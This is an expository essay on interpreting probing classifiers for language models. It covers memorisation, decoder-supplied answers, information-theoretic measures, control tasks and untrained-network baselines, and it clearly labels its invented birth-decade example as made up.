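# How to tell whether a probe unlocks a network's knowledge or learns the task itself

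## What a probe is, and what it means to say that it unlocks knowledge

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, an algorithm runs the network on example after example and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. A language model is a neural network that takes text and outputs a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. It computes this output through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The network's representation of an input at a given layer is the list that layer produces for that input. In Llama-2-7B, an open language model with about seven billion weights, a representation is a list of 4,096 numbers for each word fragment. After training, the weights stay fixed and only the representations change from input to input.

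Nobody can read such a list by eye, so researchers train a second, much smaller model, called a probe, to read it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the standard arrangement, in which a network already trained for its own task takes an input and produces a representation at some layer, and the probe uses that representation to predict a property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun. The most common probe is linear. For a choice among categories, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) writes it as ŷ = softmax(Wh + b), where h is the representation, W and b are the numbers that the probe learns, and softmax turns raw scores into probabilities. To train the probe, researchers collect inputs whose right answers they know, record the network's representation of each, and adjust W and b until the predictions fit the answers. They leave the network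 itself unchanged. *Probing artificial neural networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) traces the practice to neuroscience, where researchers had been training models on brain recordings for more than a decade before anyone tried the same on artificial networks.

A "decoder" is any trained readout of a network, and a probe is the simplest kind. A decoder can also be a whole language model trained to answer questions about another model's representations, or a fine-tuned copy of the network under study. Fine-tuning means training an already trained network further, usually briefly, on examples of a particular task, which changes its weights. Light versions change only a small set of parameters. The fine-tuned network gives the answers itself, without a separate readout.

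### The inference at issue

People usually want to conclude from such an experiment that if the decoder answers correctly, the network knew the answer. Belinkov found that researchers took good probing performance as a sign of the representation's quality, of how readable its information is, or of how easily that information can be extracted, often without defining any of these precisely. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, ask whether the representation encodes the structure or the probe has "just learned the task". This is hard to settle because a decoder of this kind has to see correct answers during training, so its later correct answers could come from what the representation encodes or from what the decoder learned in training.

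Fine-tuning raises the same doubt. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that whether a capability is latent or absent, the model can fail the task before fine-tuning and its accuracy can rise with more data. The type of training doesn't settle whether the capability was already there either. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that training on good enough demonstrations may give a model behaviours it would not have produced on its own, while reinforcement learning (training by reward) under tight constraints may only amplify behaviours it already had.

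### Four sources of a right answer

The decoder may hold a memorised mapping from training items to their labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) describes a decoder that does only this and has no learned parameters. It returns the stored label for any item that appeared in training and guesses the most common label for any other item. The representation only has to contain enough detail to tell items apart.

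A decoder that does well on new items has learned one readout rule that works beyond its training set. Such a general decoder can be right for three different reasons.

The probe may be reading knowledge that the network holds. In that case, the network's own training put the answer into its weights, the weights carry it into the representation when the network processes the item, and the probe has learned where in that list of numbers to find it.

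The probe may be computing the answer itself. In that case the representation only preserves the input, such as the spelling of a name or the words of a sentence, and the probe has learned how to get from there to the answer. Neuroscientists call the mistake of overlooking this possibility "decoding from the retina", a term Ivanova and colleagues recommend to machine learning. A powerful enough decoder could identify objects from the activity of the retina, but it would not follow that the retina recognises objects. Barez and colleagues make the same distinction between a property that is *computable from* a representation and one that is *encoded in* it.

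The answer may also come from the decoder itself. A linear probe that starts from arbitrary numbers has no prior knowledge, but a language model used as a decoder has been trained on an enormous amount of text. If the representation reveals that the input concerned Marie Curie, this decoder can supply her year of birth from its own weights, whether or not the network being probed encodes it. Barez and colleagues describe a closely related failure in verbalisers, the language models that describe another model's activations in words. The verbaliser reconstructs the original input and infers a plausible explanation from that. They report that recent studies found such failures to be severe and prevalent.

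Only reading is unlocking, which means making usable what the network already held (many papers call it elicitation). Memorising and computing are forms of relearning, in which training puts the answers or the skill into the decoder or, in fine-tuning, into the network's weights (many papers call this teaching). Bringing is neither unlocking nor relearning, because the answer existed before the experiment, but in a model other than the one being studied. A claim of unlocking requires success on new items, where a memorised mapping fails, but that success does not prove unlocking, because computing and bringing also produce it.

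Scientists need to know whether a probe unlocks knowledge or learns the task in order to tell whether an experiment has described the network or only the decoder trained on top of it. The distinction also matters for judging what a model could do, because it affects how much data and computing power someone would need to bring out an ability. Donoway and colleagues note that a latent capability may need very little of either, which puts it within reach of people with few resources, whereas a capability that training must supply presents a higher and more predictable barrier.

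### An invented example: the birth decades of 200 people

This experiment and its results are made up. We take 200 people, twenty born in each decade of the twentieth century, so a blind guess at someone's birth decade is right 10% of the time. We feed each name to a language model and record the 4,096-number representation at the end of the name. We then train decoders to predict birth decade from the representations of 150 people, fifteen from each decade, and test them on the other 50.

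| Decoder | Right on the 150 training people | Right on the 50 test people |
|---|---|---|
| Memoriser | 100% | 10% |
| General decoder, reading the representations | about 90% | about 90% |
| General decoder, given the names alone | about 25% | about 25% |

The memoriser can easily get a perfect training score. A linear probe with ten possible outputs has 10 × 4,096 + 10 = 40,970 adjustable numbers and only 150 answers to fit. Unless some of the 150 representations are combinations of the others, some setting of W reproduces the answers exactly, even if the experimenter assigned the decades at random. With this few examples, linear probes can memorise as well as anything else, despite their reputation for being too simple to do so.

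Larger samples reduce the problem but don't remove it. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) fitted a birth-year probe to Llama-2-7B with 8,000 people, about twice as many as the representation has dimensions, and scored it on the same people. The plain linear fit left a mean squared error of 0.067 on a target whose variance was one, so it accounted for about 93% of the variation in birth years. But a regression with 4,096 inputs and 8,000 cases would be expected to account for about half of the variation (4,096/7,999) even if someone had shuffled the birth years among the people. The 93% therefore doesn't measure how much the network knows about birth years. This isn't a fault in the experiment, because Emneby and colleagues were investigating whether the network uses what the probe finds.

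In the invented example, the probe's 90% accuracy on test people means it got 45 out of 50 right. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 96%, but a probe that had only memorised its training examples would score far lower.

The names-only decoder never sees the language model. From the names and 150 examples, it has learned that some first names belong to the 1920s and others to the 1980s, and it gets 12 or 13 of the 50 test people right. Blind guessing would reach 12 only about three times in a thousand, so the decoder has learned something that carries over to new people without unlocking any of the network's knowledge. If a probe on the representations had scored 25%, an experimenter could easily have reported it as two and a half times chance and concluded that the network had some idea of when people were born. A probe here should be compared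 with the decoder's 25% rather than the 10% expected from guessing, and even 25% may be too low, since a better decoder might learn more from the names.

Barenholtz (2026) made this kind of comparison in *World Properties without World Models*, using some 37,500 historical figures whose year of death earlier researchers had decoded from Llama-2. Barenholtz replaced the network's representations with static word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that summarise which other words each word tends to appear near, and averaged them over the words of each name. For people held out from training, probes on these averages accounted for 42% to 57% of the variation in year of death, compared with 78% for probes on Llama-2-7B. The network's advantage was mostly in placing people in the right century, and neither kind of representation was useful for ordering people within a century. The median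 error was 95 years for Llama-2-7B and 175 years for one set of word vectors.

Unlike the names-only decoder in the invented example, this baseline already contains some information about dates. The vector for "Charlemagne" is based on the words that appear near the name in billions of words of text, so it contains something about when he lived. Some of the baseline's score therefore comes from stored knowledge, and subtracting it from the network's score would understate how much knowledge the network holds. Barenholtz concludes only that decoding alone cannot distinguish a representation of dates from ordinary word associations that happen to correlate with them.

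The table does not rule out that the decoder supplied the answers itself. A language model trained to describe representations could have scored the same 90% by working out each name from the representation and then recalling the decade on its own. This worry does not apply to a linear probe, so for a linear probe the gap between 25% and 90% is fairly good evidence that the network held the birth decades of most of these people.

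### Why facts are easier to test than skills

The evidence is that strong only because birth decades are close to arbitrary. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) defines facts as arbitrary when the correct answer to each question is drawn uniformly at random from that question's set of possible answers, independently of every other question. Its example is birthdays, with one right date and 364 wrong ones.

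By definition, the answer to a new question about an arbitrary fact is independent of both the answers seen in training and the question's wording. A decoder that neither reads the answer from the network nor already contains it has nothing else to go on. On new birthdays it will therefore be right one time in 365 on average, however powerful it is and however many examples it trained on. Neither memorising the training answers nor computing an answer from the question can improve on that, so a score of even 10% on new people would be about 36 times what a decoder could achieve by learning the task itself. Real facts are seldom fully independent, as the first names showed, and it takes some care to choose facts that don't help with guessing one another.

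A drawback of using arbitrary facts is that the network may not know them. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in a model's training text appear there exactly once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong before any further training. A decoder that reaches only 90% accuracy may therefore have recovered everything the network knows.

The argument fails for skills, because a skill follows a rule and a decoder can learn a rule from examples. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) distinguishes arbitrary facts from systematic ones such as arithmetic. Even a linear probe can learn to add. Suppose that a network reads "34 and 51" and its representation h encodes both numbers linearly, so that u·h = 34 and v·h = 51 for some lists of coefficients u and v, and the same lists recover the numbers in other pairs. Then (u + v)·h = 85. A linear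 probe trained on sums can find u + v and then give the right sum for pairs it has never seen, although the network may never have added anything. Using only simple probes doesn't prevent this, because a linear probe is already the simplest in common use.

The same problem arises with grammar, on a larger scale. Hewitt and Liang trained their standard part-of-speech probes on 39,832 sentences, enough for a probe to learn much about which words are nouns. So they compared the real task with a control task whose labels are random, which a probe can only memorise.

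Letter counting illustrates this difficulty for fine-tuning. Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly answered 1. If someone fine-tuned V3 on a few thousand correctly counted words, it would presumably do well on new ones. But its score could be the same whether the training brought out a skill V3 already had or taught it to count.

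## What theory says a successful decoder can and cannot prove

### How many labellings a linear probe can fit

A linear probe on representations of 4,096 numbers each can reproduce far more than 150 arbitrary answers. When each label has two possible values, the exact limit follows from a theorem that the information theorist Thomas Cover published in 1965.

Take N points in a space of d dimensions and mark each with a plus or a minus. There are 2^N ways to do this. A linear classifier divides the space with a flat boundary, a hyperplane, and answers "plus" on one side and "minus" on the other. Cover counted the labellings for which some hyperplane through the origin gets every point right. He assumed that the points are in general position, meaning that every set of d points is linearly independent. Randomly scattered points satisfy this with probability one. The count then depends only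 on N and d:

C(N, d) = 2 × [ (N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1) ]

Here (n choose k) is the number of ways to pick k items out of n.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the formula by adding one point at a time. Any separable labelling of the first N points extends to the new point in at least one way, since a separating hyperplane must put the point on some side. It extends both ways if a separating hyperplane passes through the new point, because a slight tilt can then put the point on either side. Requiring the hyperplane to pass through a given point removes one dimension, so C(N, d−1) labellings extend both ways. Hence C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1), and repeating this step from a single point gives the sum above. Cover and Efron, in *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere* (1967), credit the count to the nineteenth-century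 mathematician Schläfli.

Probes usually have a bias, the number b that lets the boundary miss the origin. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, puts a 1 in front of every point's coordinates, which turns a problem with a bias in d dimensions into one without a bias in d + 1. A probe with a bias on a 4,096-number representation therefore works in 4,097 dimensions. If N is also 4,097, the bracket counts all the ways to choose any number of items from 4,096, which comes to 2^4096. C(N, d) is then 2^4097, the total number of possible labellings. So the probe can fit any two-way labelling of up to 4,097 representations in general position without error, including one made by tossing coins.

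By the same formula, the probe can still fit about 98.5% of all labellings of 8,000 representations, exactly half at 8,194, and only about 1% at 8,400. Cover therefore put the capacity of a linear classifier at two random patterns per adjustable weight. Emneby and colleagues fitted their birth-year probe to 8,000 people. If a coin toss had decided who was labelled "early" and who "late", a linear probe could almost certainly have fitted those labels perfectly too. Real representations may lie in a flat region with fewer dimensions, and the limit then falls with the dimension of that region. Even so, we can't infer anything about a network from training accuracy at these sample sizes.

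Cover also considered whether a perfect fit determines how a new point will be classified. He called a new point ambiguous if some of the hyperplanes that fit the training set perfectly put it on the plus side and others put it on the minus side. With random labels and no more training points than dimensions, every new point is ambiguous. At two points per dimension, about 98% still are in a space of this size, and at three per dimension about half are. Cover's calculation leaves out the clustering of real categories and the tendency of training methods to place the boundary midway between the groups. Probes that succeed on new items presumably do so because of factors like these. Held-out accuracy is therefore evidence of a systematic relation between representation and label, but it doesn't establish what kind of relation.

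### Why the representation never holds more than the input

Information theory seems like the natural tool for this. The entropy of a property Y, H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), measures uncertainty about Y in bits. A yes-or-no property with equally likely answers has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among ten equally likely birth decades has 3.32 bits. The mutual information I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X) is how much learning X reduces uncertainty about Y on average. Claude Shannon introduced this measure in 1948, and "Shannon information" below means mutual information.

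Let X be the input and R = f(X) the network's representation of it. Someone who already knows X learns nothing further from R, because R follows from X. So I(X; Y) equals the information that X and R carry together, and that splits into two parts:

I(X; Y) = I(R; Y) + I(X; Y | R)

The last term is the information about Y that the input would add for someone who already had the representation. It can't be negative, so I(R; Y) ≤ I(X; Y). This is the data-processing inequality, which means that computing on data never adds Shannon information. If the encoding is lossless, so that some function recovers X from R, the same argument in reverse gives I(X; Y) ≤ I(R; Y), so the two are equal.

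*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel et al.) applies this to BERT, an early language model from Google. The paper assumes that BERT never gives two different sentences the same representations. This is a mild assumption if we ignore rounding, since there are uncountably many possible vectors for only countably many sentences. BERT's representations then contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Conditional probing* that this is a weak requirement for an encoding, since giving every sentence its own serial number would also meet it.

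The result is even stranger for facts. In the invented example of 200 people, each name belongs to one person with one birth decade, so the name alone carries the full 3.32 bits of information about the decade. The language model adds no information, even if it learned those birth decades from billions of words of text and the name is only a string of letters. This is because mutual information is defined by the true distribution, as if whoever receives the name already had the complete table of names and decades. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) attribute such unintuitive results to this assumption in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*. The assumption removes the distinction we want to draw, because it treats reading a stored decade and looking it up elsewhere as the same thing.

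### The dispute over simple and powerful probes

Pimentel and his co-authors accepted the consequence. If probing means estimating mutual information, then any probe yields a lower bound on it,

I(R; Y) ≥ H(Y) − H_q(Y | R)

where H_q is the probe's average loss in bits, measured under the true distribution. The gap between the two sides is the distance between the probe's probabilities and the true ones, so a better probe gives a tighter bound. They concluded that researchers should always take the best-performing probe, however complex. The paper calls Hewitt and Liang's choice between encoding the structure and learning the task a false dichotomy, because on the mutual-information view there is no difference between the two. It also objects to penalising probes that memorise, on the ground that learning a language involves a good deal of memorising.

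Others had argued for simple probes, usually linear ones. As Belinkov describes their reasoning, a linear probe reveals features that the network uses, whereas a complex one may infer features that the network never uses. This reasoning is unreliable because a linear probe can add two numbers that the network stored but never added, and a network may use a feature that no linear probe can find.

Some experimental results in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* appear to conflict with the paper's own theory. Pimentel and his co-authors compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of the sentence around it. For each estimate, they trained 50 deep probes and kept the best. BERT's representation of a word determines which word it is, so it can't contain less information than fastText's. The results for English parts of speech are consistent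 with this. From an initial 3.61 bits of uncertainty, the BERT probe left 0.23 bits and the fastText probe 0.39. But for Turkish, the BERT probe left 0.36 bits and the fastText probe only 0.23. BERT did worse in six of the eleven languages, though in Telugu the gap was close to zero. Pimentel and his co-authors attribute these negative results to the difficulty of learning the relevant functions from a finite training set. If so, even with the strongest probes available, the estimates measure how readily a probe learns to extract the property from that amount of data.

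The paper concedes much of this. It ends by asking the field to stop concentrating on probe size or information and to define "ease of extraction" properly, and it grants that a perfect probe would teach us about language and nothing about the representation. Hewitt and colleagues accept the mathematics but draw the opposite conclusion, that "estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing". An encrypted document has the same mutual information with its topic as the plain text does, but decrypting it is still useful, and so is BERT's processing of a sentence. Pimentel and Cotterell later largely agreed, writing that with unlimited data and computation there would be no point in using pre-trained representations.

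This seems right, because if "encodes" means "has mutual information with", a representation encodes every property that anyone could work out from the input, and the word doesn't help us decide what a network knows. The argument for using the strongest probe is sound if the goal is to estimate mutual information, but few experimenters want that quantity. In practice the two camps differed less than they seemed to. Belinkov cites a later finding by Zhu and Rudzicz that the paper's way of comparing probes, subtracting what word-only vectors provide, was almost equivalent to Hewitt and Liang's selectivity.

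### Information that a given decoder can use

The missing element is a limit on the decoder. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start by fixing a predictive family V, which is the set of decoders that an observer may use. It might contain all linear probes, or all networks of a certain size. They then define the uncertainty about Y that remains for such an observer:

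H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[ −log₂ f[x](y) ]

Here f[x](y) is the probability that decoder f gives to the right answer y after seeing x, E is the average over the true distribution, and "inf" is the lowest average loss that members of V can reach or approach. Writing H_V(Y | ∅) for the same quantity when the decoder sees nothing, they define the usable information from X to Y as

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

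Usable information is never negative as long as the family V lets the observer ignore X. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information. If V contains linear predictions with Gaussian errors of fixed size, it equals the variance that a linear regression accounts for, so anyone who reports that variance for a birth-year probe is already estimating usable information.

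Under this definition, computation can create information. Xu and colleagues give the example of a message encrypted with an RSA public key. Ordinary language-processing functions can extract almost no information about the message's topic from the ciphertext, but plenty from the decrypted text.

The parity of two bits shows how much the choice of V matters. Let a and b be independent fair coin tosses, each 0 or 1, and let Y be 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Suppose a network's representation is the pair (a, b). Y has 1 bit of entropy and the pair determines Y, so the Shannon information between the pair and Y is 1 bit.

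A linear probe computes a score z(a, b) = w₁a + w₂b + c and turns it into a probability. Its loss is log₂(1 + e^z) on the two even cases, (0, 0) and (1, 1), and log₂(1 + e^(−z)) on the two odd ones. All four losses are therefore values of the same function, log₂(1 + e^t), with t equal to z(0,0), z(1,1), −z(0,1) and −z(1,0). These four values of t add up to zero for any choice of weights. Because the function is convex, the average loss is at least its value at t = 0, which is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The best linear probe therefore has the same loss as assigning each label a probability of 1/2, and the usable information is zero. Cover's formula also implies that some labellings can't be separated. For four points in a plane, with a bias, it gives C(4, 3) = 14 separable labellings out of 16, and for the corners of a square the two exceptions are parity and its opposite.

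Now suppose the network also computes the product ab and passes on (a, b, ab). Parity equals a + b − 2ab, which is linear in these three numbers, so a linear probe can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero by scaling up its weights.

| Decoder family V | Usable information about parity in (a, b) | In (a, b, ab) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Probes with a small hidden layer | 1 bit | 1 bit |
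| All functions (Shannon information) | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Only the linear family shows that the second network did some useful work. But the result doesn't show that this network computed parity, because it computed a product and the probe did the rest of the computation. A score of zero wouldn't show that a network had not computed parity, either. If the network stored the answer as the size of a number, 0 for even and 1 for odd, but gave the odd cases a random sign, a linear probe on that number would again do no better than a coin flip. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), which builds on the framework, makes the general point that a highly nonlinear encoding can have high total information and low usable information.

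Usable information therefore restates the question of whether a probe reads or computes a property in terms of the family V, but doesn't answer it. Hewitt and colleagues sensibly recommend treating V as a hypothesis about the form in which a network stores a property, and choosing it for reasons outside the probing experiment. A statement such as "the representation contains 0.9 bits about part of speech" is therefore incomplete unless it names the family.

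The amount of data also matters. Xu and colleagues prove that an estimate of usable information from n examples comes close to the true value, with an error that typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The error bound includes a measure of the family's capacity, how well it can fit random signs, so a rich family needs more examples before its score is reliable. The true value also assumes that the observer has found the best decoder in V, however many examples that took. Pimentel and Cotterell instead include the amount of data in the definition. Their observer starts without knowing how the representation relates to the task and updates its beliefs with each labelled example. With very few examples, their measure can fall below zero, because the observer overfits BERT's long vectors and predicts worse than it would with no representation. As examples accumulate, the measure approaches usable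 information. Code length, covered later, accounts for the amount of data in another way.

### Subtracting what a baseline already gives

A names-only decoder got a quarter of the invented birth decades right. Hewitt and colleagues found a flaw in correcting for this by subtracting the decoder's score from the probe's. Suppose a representation records a word's part of speech only when it differs from the word's usual one, as when "love" is a verb in a text where it is mostly a noun. Most words are unambiguous, so a probe on this representation scores worse than a probe on the words alone, and the subtraction gives a negative number even though the representation contains exactly the information the words lack.

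Their remedy is to give the baseline to both probes. One probe sees the baseline B joined to the representation R, the other sees B joined to a row of zeros, and the difference between their scores estimates the conditional usable information:

I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R)

They tried this with linear probes on two language models, ELMo and RoBERTa. The baseline was each model's input layer, where every word still has a fixed vector. On ELMo, plain subtraction gave 0.20 bits about part of speech in the first layer above the input and 0.16 in the second, while conditioning gave 0.22 and 0.20. Much of the apparent decline had come from information that the input layer already supplied. On RoBERTa, part-of-speech information also seemed to decay in the later layers, but the part not available from the input layer persisted much deeper. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning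 did not change the pattern across RoBERTa's layers.

Conditional usable information has two weaknesses for our purposes, and both follow from the formula. The first term, H_V(Y | B), depends on how well the probe family can predict Y from the baseline. A linear probe can extract little from the letters of a name, so a network that merely rearranged the letters into a more convenient form would be credited with knowledge of birth decades. A more powerful family reduces that problem but creates another. Suppose the baseline is the bit a, the representation is the bit b, and Y is their parity. On its own b has no information about Y, but if the probe has a and can compute parity, the measure assigns b a full bit. Conditional usable information is a better subtraction than the ordinary one, but it measures the representation's contribution to a joint computation, and the decoder may be doing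 most of that computation.

### Knowledge as what would have been different

All the measures so far hold the network fixed and vary the inputs. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) instead consider how the weights would differ if a fact were different. They studied unlearning, which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a language model, and wanted to define exactly when it has removed a fact and not just made it harder to reach. Their example is the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, the training text would have been different, and so would the weights of a model that learned from it. Unlearning has removed the fact if the weights afterwards would not be predictably different in the two cases, though they may still differ through the randomness of training.

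Formally, Y is the answer, now a random variable, and θ stands for the weights, which are random too because they depend on Y. An unlearning process U has fully removed the fact if and only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

The same idea defines when a model holds a fact. Its weights θ hold the answer Y if the mutual information between them, I(θ; Y), is greater than zero.

This avoids the earlier problem because the question "When was the WHO founded?" is the same in both worlds, whether the answer is 1948 or 1949. The input therefore contains no information about Y. Neither does a lossless encoding of it, such as the serial-number code, which earlier had as much Shannon information as BERT. A representation can differ between the two worlds only because the weights do.

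The data-processing inequality, which had made probing look pointless, now supports the inference that experimenters want to draw. A probe's output on this question depends on the network's weights θ and on T, the answers to other questions that the experimenter used for training the probe. (Any randomness in the probe's training is irrelevant to Y.) So the output can't carry more information about Y than θ and T carry together:

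I(output; Y) ≤ I(T; Y) + I(θ; Y | T)

If the facts are independent, the training answers carry no information about this fact, and I(T; Y) is zero. Anything the output reveals about Y then came through the network's weights, so there is no need to restrict the probe's power. If the decoder is a language model with its own knowledge of the WHO, the inequality must include another term for the decoder's weights, and the conclusion fails unless we can show that this term is zero.

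Deeb and Roger acknowledge that the definition is narrow. It applies only to questions whose answers are practically impossible to guess. A model with a rough idea of history could rule out that the WHO is a million years old without having learned anything about its founding. The definition also excludes skills such as addition. The sum of 34 and 51 could not have been 86, so there is no alternative world where the answer is different and the weights could be compared.

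Measuring I(θ; Y) directly is close to hopeless. We have only one actual history, which gives us one answer and one trained model. Comparing worlds would require training many models from scratch, half of them on text altered throughout to give 1949, and then looking for a systematic difference between the two groups. With perhaps twenty models of seven billion weights each, Cover's theorem applies again, so if the models' weights are in general position, a linear classifier can separate the models under any labelling.

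The quantity is still Shannon information, so it also counts information that would take unlimited computation to extract. A changed date in the training text might leave a faint but predictable trace in the weights that no practical method could turn back into an answer. Under the definition, the model would still hold that fact. This errs on the safe side for someone worried about misuse, but it is too broad for someone asking what a model could be made to say, who needs to limit the decoder again.

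Deeb and Roger therefore use a substitute. An attacker retrains the model on some of the facts, and they measure its accuracy on others that the first set doesn't help in guessing. This uses many independent facts in one world in place of one fact in many worlds. High accuracy is strong evidence that the weights hold information about the answers. If a decoder is 90% accurate on two-choice questions whose answers are equally likely, its outputs carry at least 0.53 bits about each answer on average, and that information must have come from the weights. Accuracy near chance is weaker evidence that the information is missing, because another attack might have succeeded, so Deeb and Roger say only that the mutual information is then probably low.

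They are even more sceptical of failures by linear probes, which test only the representations that the weights produce for the chosen inputs. RMU, one of the unlearning methods they tested, disturbs a model's representations whenever a prompt touches on harmful material. Probes on RMU-treated models don't reach high accuracy, yet people have extracted harmful information from these models with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards.

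## Random labels, random networks and changed meanings as controls

A probe can succeed for several reasons. To separate them, researchers repeat the experiment with one thing changed. They assign random labels, use an untrained network, change the rules that produced the labels, or leave the network out. If the probe was reading the network's knowledge, we would expect its score to fall each time. But a probe can pass one control and fail another, because each tests for different explanations.

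### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang introduced the control task in their study of part-of-speech tagging. They used the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper sentences in which every word carries one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each distinct word and kept it the same in every sentence. If they drew "adverb" for "love", it counted as an adverb whether the sentence used it as a noun or as a verb. They drew the tags in about the same proportions as in the real task.

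Nothing about a word's spelling, meaning or grammar helps to predict its random tag. A probe can only work out from the representation which word it has been given and recall the tag that the word had in training. Hewitt and Liang scored the probes on new sentences, but most words in those sentences also occur in the training sentences. A memorised mapping can therefore do well on new sentences here, because the items it stores are words. The most it can score is the share of test words that occurred in training, plus some lucky guesses on the rest. (The next section covers the alternative of giving the training and test sets no words in common.)

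A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang obtained these results, in percent, from the first layer of ELMo above the input:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

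The four probes are about equally good on the real tags, but they differ greatly in how much they can memorise. Even the linear probe learned most of the random tags, as Cover's theorem would suggest. The probe with 1,000 hidden units learned nearly all of them, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags could in principle come mostly from memorisation.

But a probe that can memorise didn't necessarily do so on the real task. When Hewitt and Liang cut the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, accuracy on random tags fell by 12.2 points and accuracy on real tags by only 0.1. Most of the larger probe's capacity to memorise had evidently contributed very little to its score on the real tags. Selectivity measures what a probe could have done by memorising, so we can't read it as the share of the score that comes from the network.

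Finding a selective probe requires trying different methods and settings. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was the most popular way of restraining probes at the time. It made the linear probe more selective but the probes with hidden layers slightly less selective. For part-of-speech tagging, smaller hidden layers, fewer training sentences and a penalty on large weights all increased selectivity, but only at some settings.

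Hewitt and Liang also built a control for a harder task, in which the probe has to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. The control randomly assigns each word in the vocabulary one of three rules: always point to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, for a selectivity of −0.7. The selectivity is negative presumably because remembering which of three rules goes with a word is easier than parsing a sentence, so it doesn't show that ELMo lacks grammatical knowledge. Because control tasks differ in difficulty relative to the real ones, selectivities on different tasks aren't comparable.

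The ranking of a network's layers can also depend on whether we use accuracy or selectivity. Linear probes on ELMo's first layer were 97.2% accurate on real tags, against 96.6% on the second, which agreed with earlier findings that the first layer was better for parts of speech. But selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 against 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that probes there use it to guess the part of speech. If so, the first layer's small lead in accuracy is little evidence that it represents parts of speech better.

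None of this detects a probe that computes its answers. One example is the earlier linear probe that adds two numbers which a network has stored but never added. The probe gets every true sum right, but if each pair of numbers is given a random answer, there is no rule to learn, and it does no better than chance on new pairs. Its selectivity is therefore about as high as it could be, even though the probe did all the adding. Hewitt and Liang may have seen a mild case of this in their own probes. Their probe with a hidden layer often mislabelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, an error that the linear probe made much less often. They suspect that the larger probe found separate signs of "plural" and "proper noun" in the representation and combined them itself.

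Later researchers have sometimes used selectivity as a threshold for accepting a probe. In *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023) trained a probe with a hidden layer on RoBERTa. The probe scored 96% on real tags and 63% on random ones. Citing Hewitt and Liang, they judged this selectivity of 33 to be in line with probes accepted in the literature. But they used a different corpus from Hewitt and Liang, and 17 tags instead of 45. A test set with more unfamiliar words lowers the control score and so raises selectivity, even if the probe can memorise just as well. Starace and colleagues also stopped training on the control task after the number of steps the real task had taken, although random tags may take longer to learn. Their selectivity score is useful for comparing probes within their study, but it is hard to compare with scores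 from other studies.

### Untrained networks

A year before Hewitt and Liang, Zhang and Bowman (2018) changed the network instead of the labels in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*. They studied LSTMs, networks that read a sentence one word at a time and keep a running summary. Some were trained to translate, some to predict the next word, and some to reproduce their input or predict a neighbouring sentence. For comparison, Zhang and Bowman included an untrained LSTM whose weights were random numbers between −0.1 and 0.1. This network had learned nothing about English, but its representations still depended on the words it read, so anything a probe got right from them was something the probe itself had learned.

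The probes had one hidden layer and were trained on ordinary part-of-speech tagging and on supertagging, which uses 1,327 finer tags to describe how each word can combine with the words around it. When the probes had all the labelled sentences to train on, the best trained network beat the untrained one by only 3 percentage points on part-of-speech tagging and 8 on supertagging. Without this comparison, readers could easily have credited nearly all of the trained network's score to its training.

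When Zhang and Bowman gave the probes only 1% of the labelled sentences, the best trained network lost 2 points on parts of speech and 9 on supertags, but the untrained network fell below all the trained ones, and even below a lookup table that gives each word its most common tag. Their explanation is that, with plenty of examples, a probe can identify a word's neighbours from the representation and memorise which combinations of words go with which tags. To check this, they trained probes to identify the neighbouring words, and these did better on the untrained network than on any trained one. So the trained networks' lead in tagging can't have come from preserving the neighbouring words better.

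Testing a probe on an untrained network can reveal that the probe computes its answers itself, which random labels can't. If both numbers can also be read from the untrained network, the probe that adds them will work just as well there, and the experimenter will see that the network's training made no difference.

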